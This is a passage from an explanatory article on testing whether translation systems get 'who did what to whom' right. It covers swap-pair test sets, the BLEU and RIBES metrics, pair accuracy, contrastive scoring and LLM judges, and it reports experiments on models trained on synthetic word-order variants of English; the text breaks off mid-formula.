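The last weakness is that the whole set has one sentence pattern. In ordinary English, as with the president and the minister, the rule "the first noun is the subject" is enough to get every sentence right. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, offer a good model for adding a second pattern. They took 94 active sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" and varied the roles and the construction independently:

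| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer saves author | The lawyer saved the author | The author was saved by the lawyer |
| Author saves lawyer | The author saved the lawyer | The lawyer was saved by the author |

They used synonyms in the version that differed in both respects, but keeping the words the same is better for a translation test. With passives added, "the author" comes first in two sentences with opposite meanings, and a system has to use "was" and "by" to translate both. The two passives also form their own swap pair. In a second experiment, Denning and colleagues tested a wide range of constructions. Adding passives takes little work, but whether success on a single construction can count as evidence of syntax is a separate question.

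### A recipe for German to English

The same steps work for any language pair, though the grammatical details change.

1. **Choose the nouns.** Take eight masculine nouns for people, each with one obvious translation: Arzt (doctor), Anwalt (lawyer), Richter (judge), Lehrer (teacher), Bäcker (baker), Maler (painter), Sänger (singer) and Minister (minister). Avoid nouns such as "Kunde", which becomes "Kunden" as an object and so reveals its role without its article. Check that each noun is common in the smallest training set. For a commercial system whose training text is secret, everyday words are the best available substitute.

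2. **Choose the verbs.** Six will do for a first version: warnen (warn), loben (praise), besuchen (visit), kritisieren (criticize), verteidigen (defend) and unterstützen (support). None is symmetric, and none splits in two in a main clause, as "anrufen" (call) does.

3. **Generate four sentences for each pair of nouns and each verb.** Keep both nouns singular, so that the verb gives nothing away. Apart from the capital letter at the start, all four sentences contain the same words:

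| German | Correct English | "First noun is the subject" | "Doctors do the warning" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Der Arzt warnt den Anwalt | The doctor warns the lawyer | right | right |
| Der Anwalt warnt den Arzt | The lawyer warns the doctor | right | wrong |
| Den Anwalt warnt der Arzt | The doctor warns the lawyer | wrong | right |
| Den Arzt warnt der Anwalt | The lawyer warns the doctor | wrong | wrong |

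The last two columns show how a system would do if it followed only the rule for that column. The two rules produce different errors, so the set can distinguish a word-order habit from a word association. Eight nouns give 56 ordered pairs, and combining these with 6 verbs and 2 word orders makes 672 sentences.

4. **Balance the pairs.** Count how often each noun is the subject and object of each verb in the training text, and drop the most lopsided pairs. Label the sentences in the remaining pairs as more or less expected.

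5. **Add a second construction.** The passive "Der Anwalt wird vom Arzt gewarnt" and its reverse would add another 336 sentences before balancing.

6. **Have native speakers read the set.** They should check every template and a good sample of the finished sentences, with no context, and say who does what to whom. If they disagree about a sentence, it isn't fit to test a machine.

7. **Test the words separately.** Have the system translate simple sentences with only one noun, such as "Der Arzt schläft" (the doctor is sleeping), and a few easy ones for each verb. If "Anwalt" comes out wrong even there, set its sentences aside when counting role errors, and report how many that was.

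## How should the translations be scored?

Translating a set of swap pairs produces thousands of French sentences, which most researchers summarize with a single automatic score. The standard scores measure overall resemblance to a reference translation, so they give partial credit even when the subject and object are reversed. A system that only guesses which noun is the subject can therefore score fairly well.

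### BLEU and RIBES

BLEU combines the four shares of matching word runs with a penalty for outputs that are too short:

BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4).

Here *p*ₙ is the share for runs of *n* words. The brevity penalty BP is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference. In that case it is exp(1 − *r*/*h*), where *r* is the number of words in the reference and *h* is the number in the output.

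BLEU can't distinguish a reversal from a harmless change of wording in sentences this short. The reference "le président remercie le ministre ." contains 18 runs of one to four words, counting the full stop as a word. If a system swaps the two nouns, 9 of the 18 runs in its output don't match the reference. If the reference instead has "salue" for "welcomes" and the system writes the equally good "accueille", 9 of 18 also don't match.

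Bisazza and colleagues computed both BLEU and RIBES for their challenge set but published only RIBES for lack of space. The two scores rose and fell together, although BLEU fluctuated more because of word choice.

The RIBES metric was motivated by word-order errors such as role swaps. In *Automatic Evaluation of Translation Quality for Distant Language Pairs*, Isozaki, Hirao and colleagues (2010) reported that the best-known statistical translation service on the web turned the Japanese for "Mary killed John" into "John killed Mary". Statistical systems also tended to turn "A because B" into "B because A", and BLEU hardly penalized this. It gave 0.74 out of 1 to "he read the book because he was interested in world history" when the reference reversed the cause and effect.

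The score that grew out of this work, NTT's *RIBES* (Rank-based Intuitive Bilingual Evaluation Score), compares the order of the words directly:

1. Match each word of the output to the same word in the reference. If a word such as "le" occurs more than once, use its neighbor to decide which "le" it is. Leave out words with no clear match.
2. List the reference positions of the matched words in the order in which the output has them.
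3. Take every possible pair of numbers in the list and find the share that is in ascending order. Statisticians usually express this as Kendall's τ, which is twice that share minus 1. RIBES rescales τ to run from 0 to 1, (τ + 1)/2, which gives the share itself. The rescaled value is called NKT, for normalized Kendall's τ.
4. Multiply by penalties for unmatched words and for brevity.

The full formula, as Isozaki and Kouchi (2015), in *Dependency Analysis of Scrambled References for Better Evaluation of Japanese Translations*, give it, is

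RIBES = NKT × *P*^0.25 × BP^0.10,

where *P* is the share of output words that have a match. The small exponents keep the penalties mild. The 2010 version had no brevity penalty, because Isozaki and colleagues had found that it bore little relation to human judgments.

They tested their measures on 100 patent sentences that 15 systems had translated from Japanese to English. The ranking of the systems by word order and precision, with the exponent of 0.25, had a correlation of 0.94 with human ratings of how well the meaning came across, compared with 0.52 for BLEU. For translation from French, Spanish and German into English, the new measures were only about as good as the existing ones.

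### What a guess is worth

Suppose the reference is "le président remercie le ministre ." and the system writes "le ministre remercie le président ." In lowercase, the first "le" of the output matches the fourth word of the reference, because "ministre" follows it in both. The whole list is 4-5-3-1-2-6. Of its 15 pairs, 7 are in ascending order: 4-5, 4-6, 5-6, 3-6, 1-2, 1-6 and 2-6. All six words have a match and the lengths are equal, so

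RIBES = 7/15 × 1 × 1 ≈ 0.47.

For the negative sentence, "le président ne remercie pas le ministre .", the list is 6-7-3-4-5-1-2-8. Of its 28 pairs, 12 are in order, so the score is 0.43.

When the nouns differ in number, the verb changes too. If the reference is "les ministres remercient le président ." and the output is "le président remercie les ministres .", "remercie" has no match. This lowers precision slightly but also removes the verb from the list of matched words, and the score rises to 0.57.

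Capitalization also matters, because "Le" at the start of a sentence and "le" in the middle count as different words. The first word of the output therefore matches the first word of the reference, even though it now belongs to the other noun. The list for the basic example becomes 1-5-3-4-2-6, with 10 of 15 pairs in order.

| Translation with the roles reversed | Lowercase | With capitals |
|---|---|---|
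| Same number, affirmative | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Same number, negative | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Different number, affirmative | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Different number, negative | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Average of the four | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| System that guesses (half right, half reversed) | 0.74 | 0.79 |

These figures are new calculations from the formula, and Bisazza and colleagues give no chance level. Their set contains equal numbers of the four kinds of sentence, so the lowercase average applies to the whole set. With capitals, the result for all ten nouns is about 0.78. This is slightly lower than for the president and the minister because fewer articles match when some nouns take "la" or "l'".

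A system that translates every word correctly but guesses which noun is the subject therefore scores about 0.74 in lowercase, not 0.50 or 0. A system that swaps subject and object in every sentence still scores 0.47. Bisazza and colleagues report a score of 74.1, on the usual scale of 0 to 100, for a Transformer trained on randomly ordered English without case endings, which is about what guessing would score.

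The share of reversed sentences can't be calculated from a RIBES score alone, because the score also falls for other reasons. Writing "accueille" for "salue" leaves the word order correct but lowers the sentence's score to (5/6)^0.25 ≈ 0.96. A system that made a substitution like this in every sentence but reversed none would score about the same as one that reversed 8% of them and made no other errors.

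### Where word order misleads

RIBES measures word order, which indicates who did what to whom only when the output and the reference use the same construction. Isozaki and colleagues illustrate their matching procedure with "the boy read the book" and its passive, "the book was read by the boy". The passive yields the list of word positions 4-5-3-1-2, as would the absurd "the book read the boy". The absurd sentence scores 0.20 and the correct passive 0.18, because "was" and "by" have no match in the reference.

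Target languages with flexible word order cause the same problem even without a passive. Japanese marks each noun's role with a particle, so "John bought a PC in Tokyo" can begin with John, Tokyo or the PC. Isozaki and Kouchi give a reordered version that most Japanese speakers would consider perfect, yet it scores 0.43, below the 0.47 for the French sentence in which the wrong person does the thanking. They propose generating acceptable reorderings of the reference and using them as extra references. Bisazza and colleagues largely avoided the problem in their challenge set by translating simple sentences into French, which has a fixed word order.

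Short sentences also help, because a swap lowers RIBES less in long ones. In the 20-word sentence about the budget debate, swapping the president and the minister puts only 8 of 190 pairs out of order, and RIBES is still 0.96. The version with two harmless synonyms gets 0.97. RIBES ranks the two correctly, which BLEU doesn't, but other differences between translations would hide a gap of one or two points.

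### Pair accuracy

A more direct approach is to decide for each translation whether the roles are right and then count pairs. *Pair accuracy* is the share of swap pairs in which both sentences have the right roles. It separates systems that an average treats as equal:

| System | Sentences right | Pairs right | Lowercase RIBES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the grammar every time | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
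| Gives one output for both members | 50% | 0% | 0.74 |
| Flips a coin for each sentence | 50% | 25% | 0.74 |
| Right with half of the verbs, reversed with the rest | 50% | 50% | 0.74 |
| Reverses every sentence | 0% | 0% | 0.47 |

An average score does not distinguish the second system, which ignores word order, from the fourth, which uses word order but has apparently learned some verbs the wrong way round.

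If a system gets a share *s* of the sentences right, its pair accuracy must lie between 2*s* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and *s*. For a system that gets 95% of sentences right, that range is only 90% to 95%, so the choice between the two measures matters most for mediocre systems.

Sorting the failed pairs can also help show what went wrong. If both translations have the president doing the thanking, the system probably relied on a word association. If both translations reverse the roles, the system distinguished the sentences but assigned the roles incorrectly, as it would if it treated the first noun of every passive as the doer.

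With ten nouns and ten verbs, a short program can identify the subject and object in most translations. It checks which noun comes before the verb, using a list of acceptable translations for each noun so that "professeur" counts as well as "enseignant". It should recognize passives and pass anything unusual to a person. Translations with a missing noun belong in a separate category, since counting them as reversals would mix vocabulary errors with grammatical ones.

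### Asking for probabilities

A neural model can also assign a probability to a translation that someone else wrote. Sennrich (2016) turned this into a test in *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?* His test set, LingEval97, contains about 97,000 pairs of German translations of English sentences. Each pair consists of a human translation and a copy of it with a single error. In this method, called *contrastive scoring*, a model passes if it gives the correct version the higher probability, adjusted for length.

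The errors come in five types: a wrong article, a wrong verb number, a wrong verb particle, an added or deleted negation, and a misspelled name. None reverses subject and object. But swap pairs suit the method well, because the correct translation of each sentence is the wrong translation of its partner. If *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the two English sentences and *F*₁ and *F*₂ their French translations, the model should satisfy

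*p*(*F*₁ | *E*₁) > *p*(*F*₂ | *E*₁) and *p*(*F*₂ | *E*₂) > *p*(*F*₁ | *E*₂).

A model that ignores word order assigns the same probabilities whichever English sentence it receives, so it can satisfy only one of the two.

Probabilities also reveal partial knowledge. Suppose a model's log-probability for *F*₁ is higher than for *F*₂ by 3 when the source is *E*₁ and by 1 when it is *E*₂. The model fails the pair because it gives *F*₁ the higher probability both times. A bag-of-words model would show the same difference for both sources. Here the difference fell by 2 when the nouns changed places, so word order did influence the model, though not enough to overcome the word association.

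Contrastive scoring does not depend on matching a reference, and unrelated mistakes do not affect the score. In Sennrich's experiments, it distinguished three systems with similar BLEU scores, which chose the right verb number 90.7%, 85.2% and 82.3% of the time when subject and verb were more than 15 words apart.

The weakness is that the model might never write either translation. Sennrich gives a German example in which the object comes first: "Die besten Gelegenheiten in Hälfte eins hatte Robert Lewandowski" (Robert Lewandowski had the best opportunities in the first half). One model preferred the version with the plural verb "hatten", which makes the opportunities the subject. When it produced its own translation, the same model put Lewandowski first and got everything right. A model can also prefer the correct version of a pair and then make the same kind of error in its own translation.

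Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, measured how misleading this can be. They tested models for errors that the models almost never make, such as replacing a noun with "Ding" (thing), so a good test should detect almost none. But on pairs based on human translations, small models trained to imitate larger ones preferred the "Ding" version 5.3% of the time. They preferred another implausible error, the genitive case after prepositions that require the dative, 8.8% of the time.

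The cause was the unfamiliar wording of the human translations. One translated "committee" as "Gremium" and "appointment" as "Personalie", where the model would have written "Ausschuss" and "Ernennung". The model gave both members of the pair such low probability that its choice between them was weak evidence of how it would translate on its own. When Vamvas and Sennrich built the pairs from the output of commercial translation systems instead, the false alarms fell to 1.3% and 0.4%. The new pairs still exposed errors that models do make. For example, the small models gave a higher probability to a translation with a missing clause 13.7% of the time.

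Sennrich had already defended the human-written pairs on the grounds that some applications require a model to continue a translation begun by a person, and so to handle wording it would not have produced. Vamvas and Sennrich agree that such pairs are useful for testing robustness, but recommend machine-generated ones for predicting what a model will write.

This problem probably affects swap pairs less than ordinary text, since their sentences are short and most of the words have one obvious translation. Researchers can check with Vamvas and Sennrich's measure, which subtracts the score of the better member of the pair from the score of the model's own translation. A large gap means the problem may be present. But if the question is only whether a system reverses roles in practice, it's safer to judge the translations it produces.

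### Do learned metrics notice a reversal?

Many commercial services return only text, not probabilities, and the text is difficult to check by program once the sentences are varied. *Learned metrics*, such as COMET and BLEURT, could avoid both problems. They are neural networks that rate translations, some of them trained on human ratings.

*DEMETR* (Karpinska et al., 2022) tested 14 learned and traditional metrics on 35 types of altered translation. Its 31,000 examples were translated into English from ten languages. Each example pairs a decent machine translation with a copy that usually contains one deliberate error, and the metric should score the unaltered translation higher. BLEU did so 78.7% of the time, while PRISM, the best learned metric, did so 98.9% of the time.

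The list of errors includes no subject–object reversal. It does include a swap of two neighboring words, as in "imported this into country", which counts as minor. A metric that catches this swap may still miss a reversal, because the swapped phrase is bad English, whereas "The minister thanks the president" is good English with the wrong meaning. Fluent errors, such as a wrong number or "she" for "he", are closer to a reversal, and some metrics' scores changed little in response to them. Swapping neighboring words changed the scores of one version of COMET, which works without a reference translation, more than negating a statement did.

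*ACES*, a collection by Amrhein and colleagues, comes closer. Its 36,476 examples span 146 language pairs and 68 phenomena. In the "ordering mismatch" examples, the wrong translation swaps two phrases but remains fluent. In one example, the correct translation recommends coffee in the morning and chamomile tea in the evening, and the wrong one reverses the two drinks.

Another group of examples, called "lexical overlap", is harder. The wrong translation repeats nearly all the words of the reference but swaps Oslo and Zurich, while the correct translation is worded quite differently. A metric that rewards similarity to the reference's wording will score the wrong one higher. The same design would work for swapped roles. With "The president thanked the minister" as the reference, a metric would have to score "The minister received the president's thanks" above "The minister thanked the president".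 Swapping cities or drinks doesn't change who did what, so even a perfect score on these two groups wouldn't show that a metric can detect swapped roles.

Newer metrics may not handle a specific kind of error well. In *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation*, Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025) compared widely used metrics with human ratings of 900 translations containing idioms and found correlations of at most about 0.48. Idioms pose a different problem from reversed roles, but the result shows that a respected general metric can do poorly on a narrow question.

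### Language models as judges

Researchers now often use a large language model to rate translations, and its ratings can agree closely with people's overall. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), ratings by Google's Gemini-3-Flash correlated with those of native speakers at more than 0.86 for French and Indonesian and at least 0.73 for Khmer, Javanese and Ukrainian. Human annotators using the same rating method typically agree with each other at about 0.48. Giving the model a reference translation made little difference.

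Both French sentences in a swap pair are fluent and plausible, so a judge without a reference can identify the right one only by reading the English carefully. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) describes evidence that language-model judges often fail when only the source sentence shows which translation is better. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) notes that their decisions can also change with the order of the answers or the form of the prompt, and *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) adds that they tend to favor their own output. The latter study used model judges for 3,000 items but checked them against 500 that an author had labeled.

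For swap pairs, a narrower question avoids most of these difficulties. The judge sees only the French output and says who is thanking whom, and a program compares the answer with the known roles. The judge doesn't have to compare two translations or interpret the English sentence. It could still have trouble with French grammar, but this is easy to check by testing it on the reference translations first. A judge that can't identify the roles in both members of nearly every reference pair isn't fit to score model translations.

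## What did swap pairs reveal about models trained on altered English?

Bisazza and colleagues built their swap pairs for a larger study of whether languages with free word order are harder to translate, and how far case marking makes up for the lack of fixed order. Earlier results gave some reason to expect that they would be harder, since parsing (working out the grammatical structure of a sentence) and predicting whether a verb should be singular or plural had both proved harder in free-order languages.

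Comparing real languages can't settle this, because languages such as Russian and English differ in vocabulary, endings and the kinds of text that people have translated, as well as in word order. Bisazza and colleagues therefore altered only the source language and kept the texts and the target language the same.

### A toy language

The first experiment used a tiny invented language with six nouns, six verbs and six adjectives. The models translated it into an equally simple version of Dutch. Every sentence had a verb, a singular subject and a singular object, and the language came in three versions:

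- **Verb, subject, object.** "Follows the cat the dog" means that the cat follows the dog.
- **Verb, object, subject.** The same words mean that the dog follows the cat.
- **Either order at random, with case endings.** "Follows the cat#S the dog#O" and "follows the dog#O the cat#S" both mean that the cat follows the dog.

The 10,000 sentence pairs covered nearly every possible sentence in this language, so no word was rare. Word meanings did not indicate who followed whom. Bisazza and colleagues trained a BiLSTM, a small Transformer and a standard-sized one five times on each version, and counted the sentences translated entirely correctly.

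After 1,000 training steps, accuracy was perfect except for the larger Transformer on the case-marked version, probably because that model was too big for such a simple language. The models always took slightly longer to learn the case-marked version. Splitting off the case endings as separate words shortened the delay but didn't remove it. Both designs could therefore learn to identify the roles from word order or case, but the delay suggested that free-order languages might need more training data.

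In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) ran a related test on large language models. They put a grammar and word list for two invented languages in the prompt, without training the models on either language, and asked for a translation from one into the other. All the words were new, so the models couldn't rely on lexical cues.

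The source language always used subject–verb–object order. OpenAI's GPT-5 did about equally well whether the target language kept this order, moved the verb to the end or reversed the order. It was nearly perfect with small grammars and short sentences, but accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew. Verb endings mattered much more than word order. Translating from a language without agreement into one with it was hardest, even though Petty and colleagues accepted any form of the right verb. The models' most common errors involved vocabulary, such as picking the wrong word or leaving one untranslated. None of these languages had free word order, so the experiment covers only part of the 2021 question.

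### Rewriting real English

A toy language lacks the mixture of easy and hard clauses that makes ordinary text uninformative. For the second experiment, Bisazza and colleagues rewrote real English. They used a method from Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen's *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages* (2019).

The method starts with a parsed sentence, in which every word has a label for its grammatical role. A program moves the subject and object around the verb, along with everything that belongs to them. Negations, adverbs, auxiliary verbs and phrases like "for lunch" keep their place relative to the verb. To make a version of English with the verb at the end, the program changes "The man eats the apples" into "The man the apples eats". It can also add endings that mark case.

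Ravfogel and colleagues rewrote newspaper text in this way and trained BiLSTMs to predict whether the subject and object of a missing verb were singular or plural. Accuracy on subjects was 95.4% with English order, but about 90% with the two orders that put the object between the subject and the verb. The networks tended to treat the noun nearest the verb as the subject. When each sentence had a random order, accuracy was 88.6%, and adding unambiguous case endings raised it to 99.2%.

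Ravfogel and colleagues pointed out that the poor result for random word order isn't necessarily a weakness of the networks, because without informative word order or case marking, any learner would have to rely on word meanings.

For translation, the rewritten sentences also needed French versions. The newspaper text had expert annotations but no translations, so Bisazza and colleagues ran an automatic parser over the English half of Europarl and left the French half unchanged. The parser's mistakes made some sentences awkward. Bisazza, Ustun and Sportel published the adapted program as *Synthetic language generator*. It turns "The woman says her sisters often invited her for dinner" into "The woman her sisters her often invited for dinner say". The verb is "say" because they also removed number agreement.

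They made eight synthetic variants. Four had a fixed order of subject (S), verb (V) and object (O). In three others, they picked one of the six possible orders at random for each sentence. Of these three, one had no case, one had syncretic case and one had unambiguous case. In the last variant, they shuffled all the words.

The table below shows the sentences about the president and the minister under these rules. For random order, it shows one of the six possible orders for each sentence.

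| Variant | "The president thanks the minister" | "The minister thanks the president" |
|---|---|---|
| SVO | the president thank the minister | the minister thank the president |
| SOV | the president the minister thank | the minister the president thank |
| VSO | thank the president the minister | thank the minister the president |
| VOS | thank the minister the president | thank the president the minister |
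| Random order, no case | thank the president the minister | thank the president the minister |
| Random order, syncretic case | thank.arg.sg the president.arg.sg the minister.arg.sg | thank.arg.sg the president.arg.sg the minister.arg.sg |
| Random order, unambiguous case | thank.dobj.sg.nsubj.sg the president.nsubj.sg the minister.dobj.sg | thank.dobj.sg.nsubj.sg the president.dobj.sg the minister.nsubj.sg |
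| Shuffled words | minister the thank president the | minister the thank president the |

In the unambiguous system, "nsubj" marks the subject and "dobj" the direct object, and "sg" means singular. In the syncretic system, "arg" marks a noun as subject or object without showing which. (Ravfogel and colleagues used the word "syncretic" for a less ambiguous system modeled on Basque, and called this one "argument marking".)

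### Results with 1.9 million sentence pairs

Bisazza and colleagues trained a separate model on each variant. They tested each model on 5,000 held-out Europarl sentences and on the swap pairs, both rewritten in the same way as its training text. The table gives the Transformer's scores, averaged over repeated training runs. "Fixed order" is the average of the four fixed orders.

| Source language | General test: BLEU | General test: RIBES | Swap pairs: RIBES |
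|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 38.3 | 84.9 | 97.7 |
| Fixed order | 37.8 | 84.5 | 97.6 |
| Random order, no case | 37.5 | 84.2 | 74.1 |
| Random order, syncretic case | 37.3 | 84.2 | 84.4 |
| Random order, unambiguous case | 37.3 | 84.4 | 98.1 |
| Shuffled words | 25.8 | 71.2 | 83.2 |

**Ordinary English and fixed order.** Models trained on the four fixed word orders scored between 97.2 and 98.0 on the swap pairs. Bisazza and colleagues read the translations and found that the word order was always right and the missing points came from word choice, so a score of about 98 is effectively perfect.

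The model trained on ordinary English had a RIBES score of 97.7, far above the roughly 74 expected from guessing, so it used word order when it was available. Reversing the subject and object roles cuts a sentence's score roughly in half, so even if reversals caused all of the missing 2.3 points, they would affect only about 5% of the sentences.

With random word order and no case marking, the score dropped from 97.6 to 74.1. This doesn't show that the model failed to understand the language, because no system or person could do better. "The president thanks the minister" can appear in six orders in this variant, and "The minister thanks the president" can appear in the same six, so both meanings are equally likely for any string the model receives. Guessing would get half of the roles right on average, which earns a score of about 74.1.

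The random-order model is best understood as a control. Bisazza and colleagues removed every grammatical cue that distinguishes one noun from another, and scores on the swap pairs fell. On the general test, BLEU and RIBES were each only 0.3 points lower than with fixed order.

The comparison with a single fixed order is even clearer. The model trained on verb, object, subject order had general scores of 37.6 BLEU and 84.3 RIBES, each just 0.1 above the random-order model's. On the swap pairs, the fixed-order model scored 97.2 and the random-order model scored 74.1. A reader couldn't tell from the general scores that only one model had the information needed to distinguish subjects from objects.

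Word associations must have helped the random-order model do so well on ordinary sentences, but they weren't the only reason. The variants without case keep the ordinary forms of pronouns, and a form like "I" shows its role in any order. Many clauses also have no object to confuse with the subject. Only 35% of the verbs had an object in the newspaper text that Ravfogel and colleagues used. The score of 84.2 therefore shows how little ordinary text depends on the order of subject, verb and object, but it doesn't measure how much lexical cues contributed.

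Nor does it show that a model trained on ordinary English takes lexical shortcuts, because the random-order model had no word order to use.

When case endings were unambiguous, the score returned to 98.1, even though word order was still random. The Transformer could evidently use case as well as position to tell subject from object, at least with this much training data.

The syncretic endings brought the score only part of the way back, to 84.4. This may be close to the maximum, because the verb's ending seems to show only the number of its subject, which settles the roles in just the half of the pairs where the nouns differ in number. A perfect reader would then score about 98 on that half and about 74 on the other, where only guessing is possible:

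(98.1 + 74.1) / 2 = 86.1.

The Transformer came within two points of this, so the gap between 84.4 and 98 is probably due much more to information missing from the sentences than to the model failing to use the information they contained.

The BiLSTM did about as well as the Transformer on fixed order (97.9), random order without case (75.1) and random order with unambiguous case (97.7). But with syncretic case it scored 75.4, almost the same as with no case, when by the same calculation it could have reached about 86. It had apparently not learned to match verbs with nouns in number, or at least not well enough to use it here.

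Bisazza and colleagues report this difference without explaining it. The cue may have been useful too rarely in training for the BiLSTM to learn it, since it matters only when a clause has two nouns of different number whose meanings don't already show which is the subject. But the Transformer learned it from the same sentences. The models also differed in size, with six layers for the Transformer and three for the BiLSTM, so the result doesn't show that recurrent networks in general have this weakness. On the general test, the BiLSTM's scores with and without syncretic case differed by 0.2 BLEU and 0.1 RIBES, so that test didn't reveal the problem.

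The BiLSTM did well with verb-final order, which had caused trouble in the agreement experiments. Bisazza and colleagues suggest this is because their test sentences are short, with few other nouns to cause confusion, and because their models had to produce agreement only in French, where the word order is fixed.

### The puzzle of the shuffled sentences

In the last row of the table, the Transformer trained on shuffled words scored 83.2 on the swap pairs, nine points more than the random-order model. The BiLSTM shows a smaller gap in the same direction, 79.4 against 75.1. These results are odd because shuffling all the words should remove at least as much information as reordering the subject, verb and object. Shuffling turns both members of a pair into the same bag of words, so a system can only guess.

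Bisazza and colleagues don't discuss this result. One possible explanation is that the shuffled text kept subject–verb agreement. They describe removing it from the verbs in every variant, but shuffling requires no parsing, so they could easily have shuffled the original English instead. In that case, "thanks" or "thank" would identify the subject whenever the two nouns differed in number. The best possible score would again be about 86, and 83.2 is close to the Transformer's score with syncretic case.

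The scoring could also explain this result. RIBES penalizes missing words so lightly that a worse translation can score higher. A system that translates both sentences of a pair as "le président remercie le ministre" averages 0.73 in lowercase. If it leaves out "le ministre" both times, its average rises to 0.79, because there is no longer a second noun in the wrong place. A model that scored only 25.8 BLEU on ordinary text may well have dropped or garbled some nouns.

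Scoring pairs whose subject and object match in grammatical number separately from pairs whose subject and object differ would test the first explanation, since leftover agreement could help only when they differ. Counting the sentences with a missing noun would test the second explanation. Until someone runs these tests, the 83.2 is no evidence that a model can recover roles from shuffled words. Intermediate RIBES scores are also harder to interpret in general, because a score in the eighties needn't mean that a model gets most of the roles right.

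### Less training data

Most of the world's languages have far fewer than 1.9 million translated sentences, so Bisazza and colleagues repeated part of the experiment using only the Transformer, trained on samples of 100,000 and 10,000 sentence pairs. The table shows its RIBES scores on the swap pairs.

| Source language | 1.9 million | 100,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 97.7 | 92.2 | 74.2 |
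| SOV | 97.2 | 89.8 | 69.5 |
| SOV, unambiguous case | 97.7 | 86.5 | 64.9 |
| Random order, no case | 74.1 | 72.9 | 63.1 |
| Random order, unambiguous case | 98.1 | 84.5 | 57.4 |

When trained on 100,000 pairs, the model for ordinary English no longer had a near-perfect score; it scored 92.2. If 72.9, the score of the model that had to guess, represents half of the roles right and 97.7 represents all of them, then 92.2 corresponds roughly to getting the roles right in 89% of sentences, and the 84.5 for random word order with case corresponds to 73%. Both percentages are probably too low, because a model with less training also makes more mistakes unrelated to roles.

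With 10,000 training pairs, the model trained on ordinary English scored 74.2 on the swap pairs. Guessing would earn the same score if every word were right, but these models got many words wrong. The random-order model, which could only guess, scored 63.1 with the same amount of data. The verb-final model is the best comparison, because its BLEU score was close to the random-order model's (8.8 and 8.5). It scored 69.5 on the swap pairs, 6.4 points more than the random-order model. So the model probably learned something about word order even from the smallest training set, though not much.

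Case endings helped at 100,000 pairs but lowered the random-order model's score at 10,000. The most likely reason is that each noun now comes in several forms, so each form appears less often in training. In the full training text, the endings increased the number of different words by 180%. Extra vocabulary errors would also pull the score below 63.1, so a score of 57.4 doesn't mean that the model reversed more than half of the sentences.

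Free word order made learning harder even when case identified every role. With the same endings, the verb-final variant scored 2 points higher than the random-order variant with 100,000 training pairs and 7.5 points higher with 10,000. Bisazza and colleagues concluded that free-order languages with case marking need more data than fixed-order languages to reach the same quality, which is consistent with the toy-language results.

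The general test alone would have wrongly suggested that case marking was useless. At 100,000 pairs, adding unambiguous endings to random order raised the swap score by 11.6 points, but on ordinary Europarl sentences it lowered BLEU by 0.5 points and RIBES by 0.1.

Real case endings are usually messier than ".nsubj.sg", which marks role and number separately. Bisazza and colleagues therefore tried two other systems with random order. One used a single, indivisible ending for each combination of role and number, such as "kar" for a singular subject, as Russian does. The other added declensions, so different groups of nouns took different endings for the same role. With 1.9 million pairs, all three systems scored between 97.5 and 98.1. With 10,000, the simplest system scored 57.4 and the others 54.8 and 53.1. Bisazza and colleagues took this as a sign that richer endings are harder to learn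 from little data. The evidence is thin, though, because at 100,000 pairs the three scores were within a point of one another and the "kar" system was slightly ahead.

### Other target languages

French has a fixed word order and no case marking on nouns, so a model has to work out who did what to put the nouns in the right order. To check that their conclusions didn't depend on this, Bisazza and colleagues also translated some of the variants into Dutch and Czech, using 100,000 sentence pairs. Dutch has moderately flexible word order, while Czech has case marking and very flexible order. Differences in BLEU were even smaller than for French. By RIBES, the verb-final variant again did best and the case-marked one worst.

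This supports the conclusion about overall translation quality. It provides little evidence about subjects and objects, because the swap pairs exist only in English and French. RIBES is also a poor metric for a target language with word order as flexible as Czech's.

The source variants are also limited because Bisazza and colleagues chose the word order at random, whereas speakers of Russian or Turkish choose it for reasons such as putting the topic first. A model trained on a real free-order language might learn some of these regularities and use them as further cues. The experiment isolates free order from everything that normally comes with it, which makes the comparison clean but the languages unlike any that people speak.

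### What others did with the method

Bisazza and colleagues suggested that other researchers use the synthetic languages and swap pairs to evaluate translation models with built-in knowledge of syntax. The work influenced two later studies, but neither tested its models on the swap pairs.

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Semantics-aware Attention Improves Neural Machine Translation*, built a Transformer with some knowledge of sentence structure. They cite the study as evidence that Transformers struggle with atypical word order, which fits the results for small training sets but hardly fits those for 1.9 million pairs. Their method first divides a sentence into "scenes", roughly one for each event, so "I saw the dog that barked" has two, the seeing and the barking. A Transformer contains many attention heads, which control how much information each word takes from the others. Slobodkin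 and colleagues restricted one of these heads to words in the same scene.

The change improved average scores on news translation from English into German, Russian, Turkish and Finnish. In one example, an ordinary Transformer wrote in Russian that a yard never got out, when the English said this about the children who played there. The news scores don't measure how often the new model avoids such errors about who did what. On sentences where related words were far apart, the gain was only slightly larger than usual, so Slobodkin and colleagues concluded that the improvement didn't come specifically from handling difficult syntax.

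The swap pairs would not have been a good test of this model anyway. "The president thanks the minister" describes a single event, so all its words belong to one scene and the restriction has no effect. The scene also looks the same if the minister thanks the president.

Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, took up the synthetic variants instead. They trained small language models on ten Europarl languages, five with relatively fixed order and five with relatively free order, and varied how strongly they scrambled the words. The probability of a particular rearrangement π was

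*P*(π) = e^(−θ*d*(π)) / *Z*,

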